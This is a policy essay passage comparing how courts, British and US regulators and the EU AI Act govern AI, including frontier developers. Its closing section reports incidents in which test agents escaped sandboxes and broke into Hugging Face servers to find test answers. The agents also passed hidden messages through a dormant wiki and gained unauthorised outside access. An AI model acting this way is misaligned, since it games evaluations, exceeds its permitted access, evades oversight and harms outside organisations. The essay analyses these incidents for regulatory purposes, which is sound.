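Courts also must decide valid claims, even when the subject is new or politically awkward. Congress, by contrast, can spend years failing to agree on an AI law, and although every American state has considered AI bills, few have passed. Judges have let some injury suits against chatbot makers go forward even without a statute on chatbots.

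However, the parties can settle before a court resolves the legal question. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement compensated authors but produced no appeal ruling on piracy or training. Claimants have no duty to keep litigating to clarify the law for everyone else. Jamison and Chelle count this among the drawbacks of governing through courts: a few litigants pay to make rules for a whole industry, and the rest have to work out what to do from a patchwork of decisions.

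A lawsuit can force an organisation to disclose information it would prefer to keep private. The New York Times case has led to disputes about training data that no American statute required OpenAI to publish. Anthropic's suit revealed how little the Pentagon had written down before blacklisting the company. Information disclosed to an opponent may not reach the public, though, because judges often order the parties to keep commercial documents confidential.

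Documents may not explain much about the model, either. In *AI disputes in 2026*, published in Barrister Magazine, the litigator Andrew Woolsey calls evidence perhaps the biggest challenge in AI cases, since even developers may be unable to say why a system produced a particular answer. Woolsey expects courts to have less trouble with questions about oversight, such as whether a company tested the system, recorded its known faults and trained its staff. That is a good reason to think litigation can improve how companies use AI, even if judges never understand the models well.

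### Ways to get answers sooner

Wilf-Townsend wants judges to give more weight to deciding quickly and less to gathering every relevant fact. A court could, for example, rule early on whether training on lawfully bought books is fair use, relying on undisputed facts, and leave arguments about chatbot logs until later. This would leave less time for reliance to build up before a ruling. Early rulings work best for questions of law. The writers who sued Meta lost partly because their evidence was thin, and a faster timetable would make such losses more common.

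A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets conditions set in advance. It would help a hospital that is afraid to buy an AI tool, because the hospital would know beforehand what it had to do to avoid liability. For example, a legislature might protect hospitals that test a diagnostic tool on their own past cases and have a doctor review each result. If the conditions were too easy to meet, or nobody updated them, patients would lose their right to sue and get little protection in return. Bright-line liability rules, which state in advance who pays for a particular kind of harm, would give similar certainty without necessarily reducing what victims can claim.

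Outside auditors could ease the shortage of evidence. A rejected applicant's lawyer could ask for the auditor's report on a hiring tool instead of trying to reconstruct how the software worked two years earlier. Auditors would have to be competent and reasonably independent of the companies that pay them.

Agency rulemaking would make the biggest difference, since it doesn't depend on a victim noticing the harm and suing. Companies could still challenge the rules in court, so some of the delay would return. Wilf-Townsend also worries that the Supreme Court is about to make it harder to experiment with independent agencies. Even a rule that survives a challenge needs an agency with the staff and legal powers to enforce it.

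## Can sectoral regulators govern general-purpose AI?

An adequate regulator has to pass six tests:

- Power: it can give orders to the company that is able to fix the problem.
- Information: it can find out what that company knows.
- Expertise: its staff can make sense of what they find.
- Speed: it can act before the harm happens or the company replaces the product.
- Sanctions: a company loses more by breaking the rules than by following them.
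- Legitimacy: elected politicians gave it the job, it explains its decisions, and the people affected can challenge them.

A regulator that passes five of these six tests may still be ineffective because it fails the other one. For example, a well-trained food inspector who has no right to enter kitchens can do little except write to their owners.

Britain has relied on sectoral regulators for years, so it is a good place to see what they can do about AI.

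### Britain's five principles

In March 2023 the government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, and asked existing regulators to apply its five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and get it corrected. Ministers did not put the principles into a statute, so a regulator could enforce one only where its existing powers already covered it.

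The government knew about the weaknesses of this approach. According to Ritchie and colleagues, it had warned of overlapping and contradictory rules in its own 2021 strategy. A year later the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research centre, pointed to a lack of AI expertise, poor coordination and tight resources. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones said the white paper amounted to "toothless exhortation" and "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator". His second complaint has held up better than the first, because some regulators proved able to enforce their rules.

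In February 2024 ministers announced only £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills. Split equally among ten regulators, that would pay for ten specialists at each regulator for one year, at £100,000 per specialist. The government had already given £100 million to its own AI testing body.

The regulators also differ a lot in size. The Financial Conduct Authority has about 5,000 staff and an annual budget of nearly £800 million, which financial firms fund. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has about a fifth as many staff and covers almost every organisation in the country that handles personal data.

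### What the regulators have done

The Information Commissioner has shown that a regulator can find harm that its victims would never notice. In 2024 the office reported on audits of companies that sell AI hiring tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. The companies accepted all of the office's almost 300 recommendations at least in part, and no rejected applicant had to sue. But the companies had agreed to the audits, and none paid a fine.

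Its other cases show that much depends on which company it targets. In October 2023 the office issued a preliminary notice against Snap because it thought the company had not properly assessed the privacy risks of a chatbot it had launched for its users, many of them teenagers. Snap did a better assessment, and the office closed the case seven months later without a penalty. Snap had built the chatbot on OpenAI's technology, but the case was about Snap's duties as the deployer.

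The UK Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview AI £7.5 million in May 2022. The American company had collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal threw out the fine in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British law did apply and sent the case back. After more than three years, the case had dealt only with whether the regulator had the power to act.

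UK financial regulators have written no special AI rules. They hold named senior managers responsible for what a bank's systems do, and let firms try out AI products under supervision. They can also supervise an AI developer directly if the Treasury designates it a "critical third party", meaning a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system. This could help if a hundred banks depended on one model. The Treasury gained the power to designate suppliers in January 2025. A year later it had designated none, and MPs on the committee that scrutinises it complained about a "wait-and-see" approach.

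The Competition and Markets Authority examined five partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. It blocked none, and in four of the five it decided that merger law did not apply. It took 15 months to reach that conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, has the strongest formal sanctions. Under the Online Safety Act 2023 it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In November 2025 it fined the operator of a "nudification" site, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services on which users share content, so a chatbot that offers neither search nor sharing can fall outside it. After people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of women and children,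 Ofcom opened an investigation in January 2026 into X, the social network where the images spread. Its power over the standalone chatbot was less clear. Ministers have since promised to close this gap.

Sectoral regulators have had some effect, but they have mostly dealt with companies that use or sell AI products. Their dealings with the developers of the underlying models have been slow or have ended with a finding that the law didn't apply.

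### Where the model works

A medical device is close to the ideal case for a sectoral regulator. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. In a trial with 900 patients, it correctly identified 87% of those who had the disease and 90% of those who didn't. The program does one task for one group of patients, and an eye specialist can check its results.

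Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency works in a similar way. The manufacturer of a medical device must state what it is for, hold evidence that it works, and report serious incidents. The agency can order an unsafe device off the market. It knows how clinical trials should be run, and Parliament gave it these powers long before the debate about chatbots. It therefore does well on all six tests. The one reservation is that much medical software still falls into the lowest risk class, in which the manufacturer certifies its own product. The agency plans to move many AI products into higher classes.

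This system relies on the manufacturer's statement of purpose. The maker of IDx-DR said the software detects eye disease, and that statement determined who regulated it, which tests mattered and what counted as failure. The developer of a general-purpose model either makes no such statement or says the model is for everything.

### Where it leaves a gap

Suppose a developer releases a model that is slightly too prone to inventing facts when a user sounds worried. No sectoral regulator has a reason to examine the model until someone builds a product on it. A year later, banks, clinics and letting agents are using it to answer questions. Each sector's regulator can order a fix to the products it oversees, but none can normally order the developer to retrain the model.

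The gap is wider when the danger arises inside the laboratory, because there is no product or customer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, and Breese mentions reports of cyberattacks by American companies' agents on public bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. If a hospital's software had done this, the health regulator would have known who was responsible for dealing with it. No sectoral regulator is responsible for checking the containment of a model that a British developer is testing.

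Criminal law isn't much help either. Breaking into a computer is a crime, but liability under British law often depends on what a person knew or intended, and the engineer who started the test may not have intended a break-in.

Britain has concentrated its expertise in advanced AI in the AI Security Institute, while legal powers lie with several other bodies. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, employs more than 100 technical specialists. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said they were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan also described several weeks of talks with developers and the US government to "retain access" to models before release. A regulator with statutory powers would not need to negotiate for that access. As the committee points out, the institute cannot require a company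 to show it a model or report an incident, and it cannot overrule a company that disagrees with its assessment.

### The frontier bill and the cyber bill

Successive governments have accepted that there is a gap in regulation. In February 2024 the Conservatives said that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but that it was too early to introduce them. Labour's manifesto that summer promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech repeated the idea, but no bill followed. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing foreign investment. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The AI minister, however,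 saw no need for a frontier bill.

Instead, the government has used the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. On 19 October 2026 ministers tabled an amendment that, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, will help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith, a critic of the amendment, says that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier, even if the company had merely built on the developer's published weights. The new inspection and testing powers would then apply to the developer, with penalties if it refused to cooperate.

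This is a clever way to reach a developer through a sector. It would let Britain demand information from the right party and impose sanctions on it, and the minister has also talked about requiring reports of near misses. But because it depends on a link to essential services, it might not cover a model that no power company or hospital uses, or one that has never been used outside the laboratory. A cyber security law is also an odd place to deal with a model that helps somebody make a pathogen.

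The clause is weaker on legitimacy. Smith complains that the government introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left about a day for scrutiny. Much of the detail will come in secondary legislation, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The consultation on the new AI resilience powers was still open in December, so it is too early to say which developers they will cover. If the government had brought forward its frontier bill in 2024, this debate could have taken place in public.

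### American agencies and old statutes

American agencies have gone further than British ones in applying old laws to AI. The most important is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries. Other agencies have used laws on securities, age discrimination and telephone calls.

| Agency | Target | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
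| FTC | Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Facial recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Five-year ban on using the technology (2023) |
| FTC | DoNotPay | Advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it matched a real one | $193,000 settlement |
| FTC | Rytr | Sold a tool that could write fake customer reviews | Ban on the service (2024), which the FTC cancelled in 2025 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Delphia and Global Predictions | Exaggerated their use of AI | $400,000 in penalties (2024) |
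| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | iTutorGroup | Software rejected women of 55 and over and men of 60 and over | $365,000 settlement (2023) |
| Federal Communications Commission | Steve Kramer, a political consultant | Calls in a fake Biden voice discouraged people from voting | $6 million fine (2024) |

Sectoral regulators have sometimes acted quickly. Calls faking President Biden's voice went out on 21 January 2024. Eighteen days later, the US Federal Communications Commission announced that AI-generated voices counted as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers needed consent to use them.

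However, all the targets had used AI or sold a product for a fairly specific purpose. None was a frontier developer whose model had not yet caused harm. The FTC's power over deception requires a misleading claim, so it is of little use against a developer that promises little about safety. Its power over unfair practices is more promising, since it covers practices that are *likely* to cause substantial injury. But the FTC must also show that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury and that the benefits don't outweigh it, which would be difficult for a model that has only been tested in a laboratory.

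The FTC is fairly good at getting information from companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven of them, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assessed the effects of companion chatbots on children. Its sanctions are weaker because it usually can't fine a company for a first offence under its general power, and in 2021 the Supreme Court barred it from recovering money for consumers through its main route to court.

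Old statutes also protect people only while someone is willing to enforce them. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order after a new administration told it to review cases that burdened AI innovation. Although Congress had not changed discrimination law, the employment commission decided in 2025 to drop complaints that relied only on disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice hurts one group more than another. These would include a complaint about a hiring tool that marks down older applicants by a few points without any explicit age rule.

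### Loper Bright and the president's power to dismiss

For forty years American agencies had some room to stretch old laws because, under a 1984 ruling known as *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about a rule that made herring boat owners pay for the observers they had to carry, although the statute didn't say who should pay. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still give an agency discretion by statute.

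Suppose the FDA announces that a general chatbot is a medical device whenever it answers questions about chest pain, because the statute covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease". Before 2024, a developer challenging this reading in court would have had to show that it was unreasonable, but now the developer only has to persuade a judge that another reading is better. The agency might still win, but it has to consider the risk of losing before it spends two years on a rule.

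The ruling on fake voices has become less secure for a related reason. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial judges in private lawsuits need not follow the communications regulator's reading of the law on automated calls. Judges could therefore disagree about whether a cloned voice is "artificial".

*Loper Bright* makes old statutes a worse substitute for new legislation, but its effect is limited. The FTC can still sue a company that lies about its product, and courts also no longer defer to an agency that reads its own powers too narrowly. Congress could avoid most of the problem by stating that an agency may set whatever testing standards it considers necessary for frontier models.

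The courts are also changing how independent agencies are. Since 1935 a Supreme Court precedent had protected FTC commissioners from being dismissed over policy disagreements. In September 2025 the court let President Trump keep a dismissed commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office while it considered whether that protection was constitutional. An executive order in February 2025 had already required independent agencies to send their important rules to the White House for review.

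Presidential control has a democratic justification, because voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. However, a frontier regulator would make decisions worth billions of dollars to a handful of companies, and the president might like some of them and not others. After the government's treatment of Anthropic, a developer could reasonably doubt that a safety finding against it was based only on safety.

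### The argument over a central body

Ritchie and colleagues propose a separate British regulator for frontier developers. The developers would have to keep risks to society tolerable, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to regulators, customers and users. The regulator would set principles and leave companies to work out how to meet them. (The EU has given a comparable job to its AI Office.)

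The best reason for a single body is that it could deal with a fault where it starts. Ritchie and colleagues compare frontier developers to the largest banks, which governments supervise directly because so many others would suffer if one failed. A single body would also make better use of scarce staff. Suppose Britain can recruit 60 people able to test a frontier model properly. Ten regulators would get six each, probably too few to run a serious testing programme, while a single body could have all 60.

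Critics worry first about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A body that supervises five or six companies would depend on them for most of its information and many of its recruits. The danger is real, but sectoral regulators face it too. In January 2025 the British government, dissatisfied with the competition authority's plans to promote growth, replaced its head with an interim successor who had previously run Amazon's British business.

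A more practical complaint is that a separate AI regulator would duplicate existing oversight. A bank that uses a chatbot already answers to the financial and data protection regulators, and a third might ask for the same documents in a different format. Another complaint is that sector knowledge would be lost. Someone who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities may not know how staff on a busy hospital ward respond to an alarm that goes off forty times a night.

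Both complaints are strong against a central body that regulates all AI, but much weaker against one that regulates only frontier developers and not the bank or the hospital. Ritchie and colleagues point out that aviation already divides responsibility this way: manufacturers must build safe aircraft, airlines must maintain them, and pilots must fly them competently. They themselves suggest keeping the AI Security Institute as a separate source of expertise, because developers might cooperate less with testers who could also fine them.

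### Options in between

A government that doesn't want a full frontier regulator can still improve on what Britain has. The table shows which tests each option would help with.

| | Power | Information | Expertise | Speed | Sanctions | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating unit with technical staff | No | A little | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Registration of frontier models | Yes | Yes | Gradually | Yes | Yes | A little |
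| Registration of AI agents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licensed private regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

A coordinating unit is the cheapest option. Four British regulators have shared information on digital issues through a joint forum since 2020, but a forum can't test a model. A unit with engineers could examine a model once and send the results to the finance, medicines and data protection regulators. Central technical teams can be useful. In two pilot programmes that Narayan described, officials used AI to find and address 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments. But if the unit found a fault in the model itself, none of the regulators could order the developer to fix it.

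Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments should focus less on the content of AI rules and more on the institutions that produce them. The first proposal is a national register of frontier models, which Hadfield and two co-authors put forward in 2023. A developer would have to register its most advanced models before deploying them in the country, but it wouldn't have to pass any test. The developer would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the models' abilities and risks.

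Customers would do most of the enforcement. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before paying to use it, just as employers have to check that a new recruit may legally work in the country. A foreign developer that wanted British customers would therefore have to register. If a serious danger emerged, the government could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. Software could check the model's registration each time a customer sent a request.

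Requiring developers to register a model before deploying it is a good and inexpensive idea, and it would give regulators information that developers now provide voluntarily. But it would miss a dangerous model that stays in the laboratory, unless the law required registration before training. Suspending a model's registration would also do little once its weights were published, since a criminal wouldn't delete a copy. The best open models are now only months behind the frontier, so Hadfield's reason for leaving this problem for later, that open models are considerably smaller than GPT-4, is out of date.

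Registering agents addresses a different problem, which is that a supplier may not know whom to sue when an agent fails to pay. Hadfield takes an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which somebody gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million by selling things online. The agent might commission a survey, sign contracts with suppliers and hire people, then fail to pay. Companies solved this problem long ago by registering an address where anyone can deliver legal papers. An agent's registration could likewise name a responsible person or business. If the law one day let agents own property and be sued, the registration could instead identify the agent and its assets.

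Suppliers would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, so a government could stop a bad agent from doing business by revoking its registration. Registration would help courts as much as regulators, because a claimant could at least find the defendant. It would do little about an agent that breaks into a computer, because that agent wouldn't have to show its registration to anyone.

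Hadfield's most ambitious proposal is a market for regulation, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is one of the companies such a market would regulate. The government would set the required outcome, for example that self-driving cars must have fewer accidents than human drivers. It would then license several private regulators, and every company covered by the law would have to hire one. The private regulator would work out the technical requirements, test its customers' systems and enforce the rules. The government would treat a company as compliant as long as it was in good standing with its private regulator.

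American stockbrokers answer to a private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine or expel them and whose rules need a government agency's approval. But FINRA is a monopoly. Hadfield wants private regulators to compete, partly so that the government can credibly threaten to close a bad one, and partly to attract investment in better testing methods. Private regulators could also pay higher salaries than a ministry can.

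One objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a regulator that fails to meet the government's targets loses its licence and therefore all its customers, and concludes that capture is probably no more likely than with a public body. If leniency earned a private regulator an extra £2 million a year and its licence were worth £30 million, leniency would be profitable unless the government had at least a one-in-fifteen chance of catching it each year. Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. The US government officially recognised them, but before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgages securities, and many of the securities given top ratings later failed.

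The government can catch a lenient regulator more easily when it can measure the harm. Car accidents are common enough to count, and officials could measure a hiring tool's bias every year. For biological weapons, Hadfield's target is that a model should not make it easier for a terrorist to build one than existing tools do. But a strict regulator and a careless one might both go ten years without an attack, so the government could not tell them apart by their records. It would have to repeat the regulators' tests itself, which would require the specialists it had hoped the private sector would provide.

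## The European Union: a precautionary law and its postponement

The European Union already has a public regulator for frontier developers, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break them. Six days earlier, an amendment came into force that postponed much of the rest of the Act.

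### What the Act requires

The Act bans some uses of AI outright. For example, a city may not score its residents on their social behaviour, and nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025.

High-risk uses are legal but carry duties on data, documentation and human oversight. The vendor of a hiring tool must meet these duties before selling it, but checks its own compliance. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, biometric systems are the only stand-alone high-risk systems that an outside body may have to assess. For AI inside a medical device or a toy, the existing product law determines whether an outside body must assess it.

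Transparency duties cover a wider group of systems. Companies have to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, label deepfakes, and mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The Act places no special duties on most other AI systems, such as spam filters.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises. They must document the model for regulators and for the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

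The presumption that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations isn't final, since the developer can contest it and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models have four further duties under Article 55:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, which include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control
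- report serious incidents to the AI Office
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply.

### How precautionary is it?

Developers do not need the EU's permission to train or release a frontier model. The Act is therefore far from the super-strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires proof that a product is harmless.

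The bans rest on what Kaivanto calls protected values, though they look like that version. Legislators banned social scoring because they thought it was wrong, not because they were unsure whether it was harmful, and no test result would change their minds.

The high-risk rules are closest to the strong, Wingspread version. The vendor has to show that its hiring tool meets the requirements before anyone has complained about it. But this is a mild form of Wingspread, because the requirements are things like adequate data and a human reviewer, and the vendor assesses its own compliance. The transparency duties are hardly precautionary, since they give people information and let them decide.

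The systemic-risk rules follow the weak version of the precautionary principle, as stated in the Rio Declaration. They apply because of a model's size, before anyone has shown that it is dangerous, and they require measures that a careful developer would mostly take anyway.

The case for precaution is strongest where harm is catastrophic and hard to reverse, yet the Act requires more proof from the seller of a hiring tool than from the developer of a model that might help somebody attack a power grid. This is probably because the drafters started with what was basically a product safety law and added the section on models late.

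### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
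| Machine-readable marks, for generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus also lightened several duties. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. All small and medium-sized firms can now use a simplified quality management system, previously reserved for the very smallest. This may be the most valuable concession, because a full system is expensive. Once the Commission has added equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, machinery makers will mostly follow that law instead of the AI Act.

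One change in the Omnibus could help rejected job applicants by letting more companies use data on ethnicity, which privacy law protects, to find and correct bias. Without such data, a vendor can't easily check whether its tool marks down an ethnic minority. Companies must meet strict conditions to use the data, and the Omnibus doesn't require them to check for bias.

The nudifier ban covers apps designed to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers general image tools if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the rule only if they make the images on purpose. The EU wrote this ban after such apps had spread and hurt people, and pragmatists think legislation should follow harm in this way.

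### Buying time

The European Union said it delayed the law mainly because the technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The first reason is a good one, because a vendor that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what the standards would require, and might have had to redo the work. The second is more embarrassing, because the EU's own member states had not prepared for the law.

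Competitiveness was the other motive. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that regulation was holding back European technology companies. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus adopted the language of Draghi's report without its substance. Raposo thinks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, that the changes are largely cosmetic, and that the EU has only given itself more time.

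That is mostly right. The law firm White & Case likewise tells clients in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the extension "does not materially reduce the work required". The concessions to machinery makers and small firms are substantive, but the average vendor of a hiring tool will face much the same duties in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026.

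Others think the EU is deregulating too much. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that the proposal amounted to a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy and would harm consumers, for example when a biased model denied somebody a loan. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that digital-rights groups object to the wider deregulation drive, which would also weaken the GDPR, while businesses complain that it is too slow.

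The critics' case is stronger than the sixteen-month delay suggests, because some systems can avoid the duties for longer. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly, so a vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can go on selling the same version to new employers for years. Software changes often, so this exemption may not last long in practice, but it gives vendors a reason to put off improvements. The EU maintains that the Omnibus does not reduce the level of protection. That may be true of the final rules, but people who apply for jobs and loans before the rules start will have less protection than under the original timetable.

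### The AI Office's powers

The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. But the Commission could not investigate or punish anyone until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, get access to a model to test it, and order the developer to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). As a last resort, it can order the developer to withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

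A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. A company racing to release a model might well accept that, so the power to take a model off the market is probably the better deterrent.

The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's supervisory role. The office now generally supervises both the model and the product when the same company builds both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities still supervise a bank that builds its chatbot on another company's model. The office's capacity is a concern, since Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute has more specialists but no such supervisory powers.

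### The agents that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents worked in sealed-off virtual computers. They were not supposed to have internet access, and most were not supposed to communicate with one another.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem back to training runs that spring. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, and on 26 May another agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed this activity in late May, but the managers who later handled the incident did not know its significance. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call let the work continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

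On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the agents' messages. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company linked the alert to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

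Nearly all the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 unsolved ones. Many agents already had the right answer but kept going because they had read online that the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

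Most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part too, and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset.

There were at least two other cases. An Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during testing (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). And for two months in the spring, OpenAI agents passed messages to one another through a dormant German-language wiki, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

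### What the companies had to report

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for these reports of five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

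If the duty covered the Hugging Face breach and the five days ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it. OpenAI told the public within a day, so it could easily have met that deadline. But it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach to the Commission at all, because the duty applies to models on the market and the model that did most of the damage was never put on the market.

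The wiki case exposed a second gap in the code, which sets no clear deadline for reporting misbehaviour that causes no damage. Nobody has shown that the agents did any measurable harm. OpenAI did send the Commission a report, but the Commission would not disclose when. Agents occupying somebody else's website for two months is a near miss that a regulator would want to hear about, preferably before a similar incident affects a more important system.

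On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. By then or soon after, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because the documents they had volunteered were, in its view, insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

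On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Does the research exemption cover a break-in?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market or into service. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because OpenAI was running an internal test of an unreleased model. The preamble's *Recital 25*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this reading because it expressly extends the exclusion to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity".

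One possible reply from the Commission is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, as people familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg. Article 55 supports this view because it requires developers to assess risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its use. But OpenAI could answer that the requirement covers only the development of models it goes on to sell.

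Another argument is that the Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions apply despite the exemption (artificialintelligenceact.eu), since Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting. However, those rules cover trials that a company plans, and this one was unplanned.

The Commission's best argument probably concerns GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI first disclosed the breach, in a statement quoted by KQED, it distinguished Sol from "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that Sol had already been released. If Sol was on the EU market by July, the duties to report incidents and reduce risks applied to it, and it would be strange if a developer could suspend those duties by running the model in a test. The Commission would then have a case about the smaller part of the incident. OpenAI could still object that the breach happened in July, before the Commission could impose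 fines.

The exemption probably protects the tests of the internal model, and the Commission has a reasonable but narrow case on the rest. The Act's preamble also requires researchers to obey other EU law. Hugging Face could sue regardless of what the Commission decides.

### A law that foresaw the danger but not the place

The Commission's list of systemic risks includes the possibility that developers might lose control of a model, but the EU made the mistake of starting the duties when a product goes on sale. That timing works for a lift, which can't hurt the public while it is still in the factory. A model, however, can attack a company on another continent during testing, and developers run their most dangerous tests before release, often with some safeguards switched off.

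The power to request information, the least specific part of the law, has worked best. Nobody drafted it with runaway agents in mind, but the AI Office could use it within weeks. It applies to OpenAI and Anthropic because they sell other models in Europe, but a laboratory that had released nothing might be able to ignore it.

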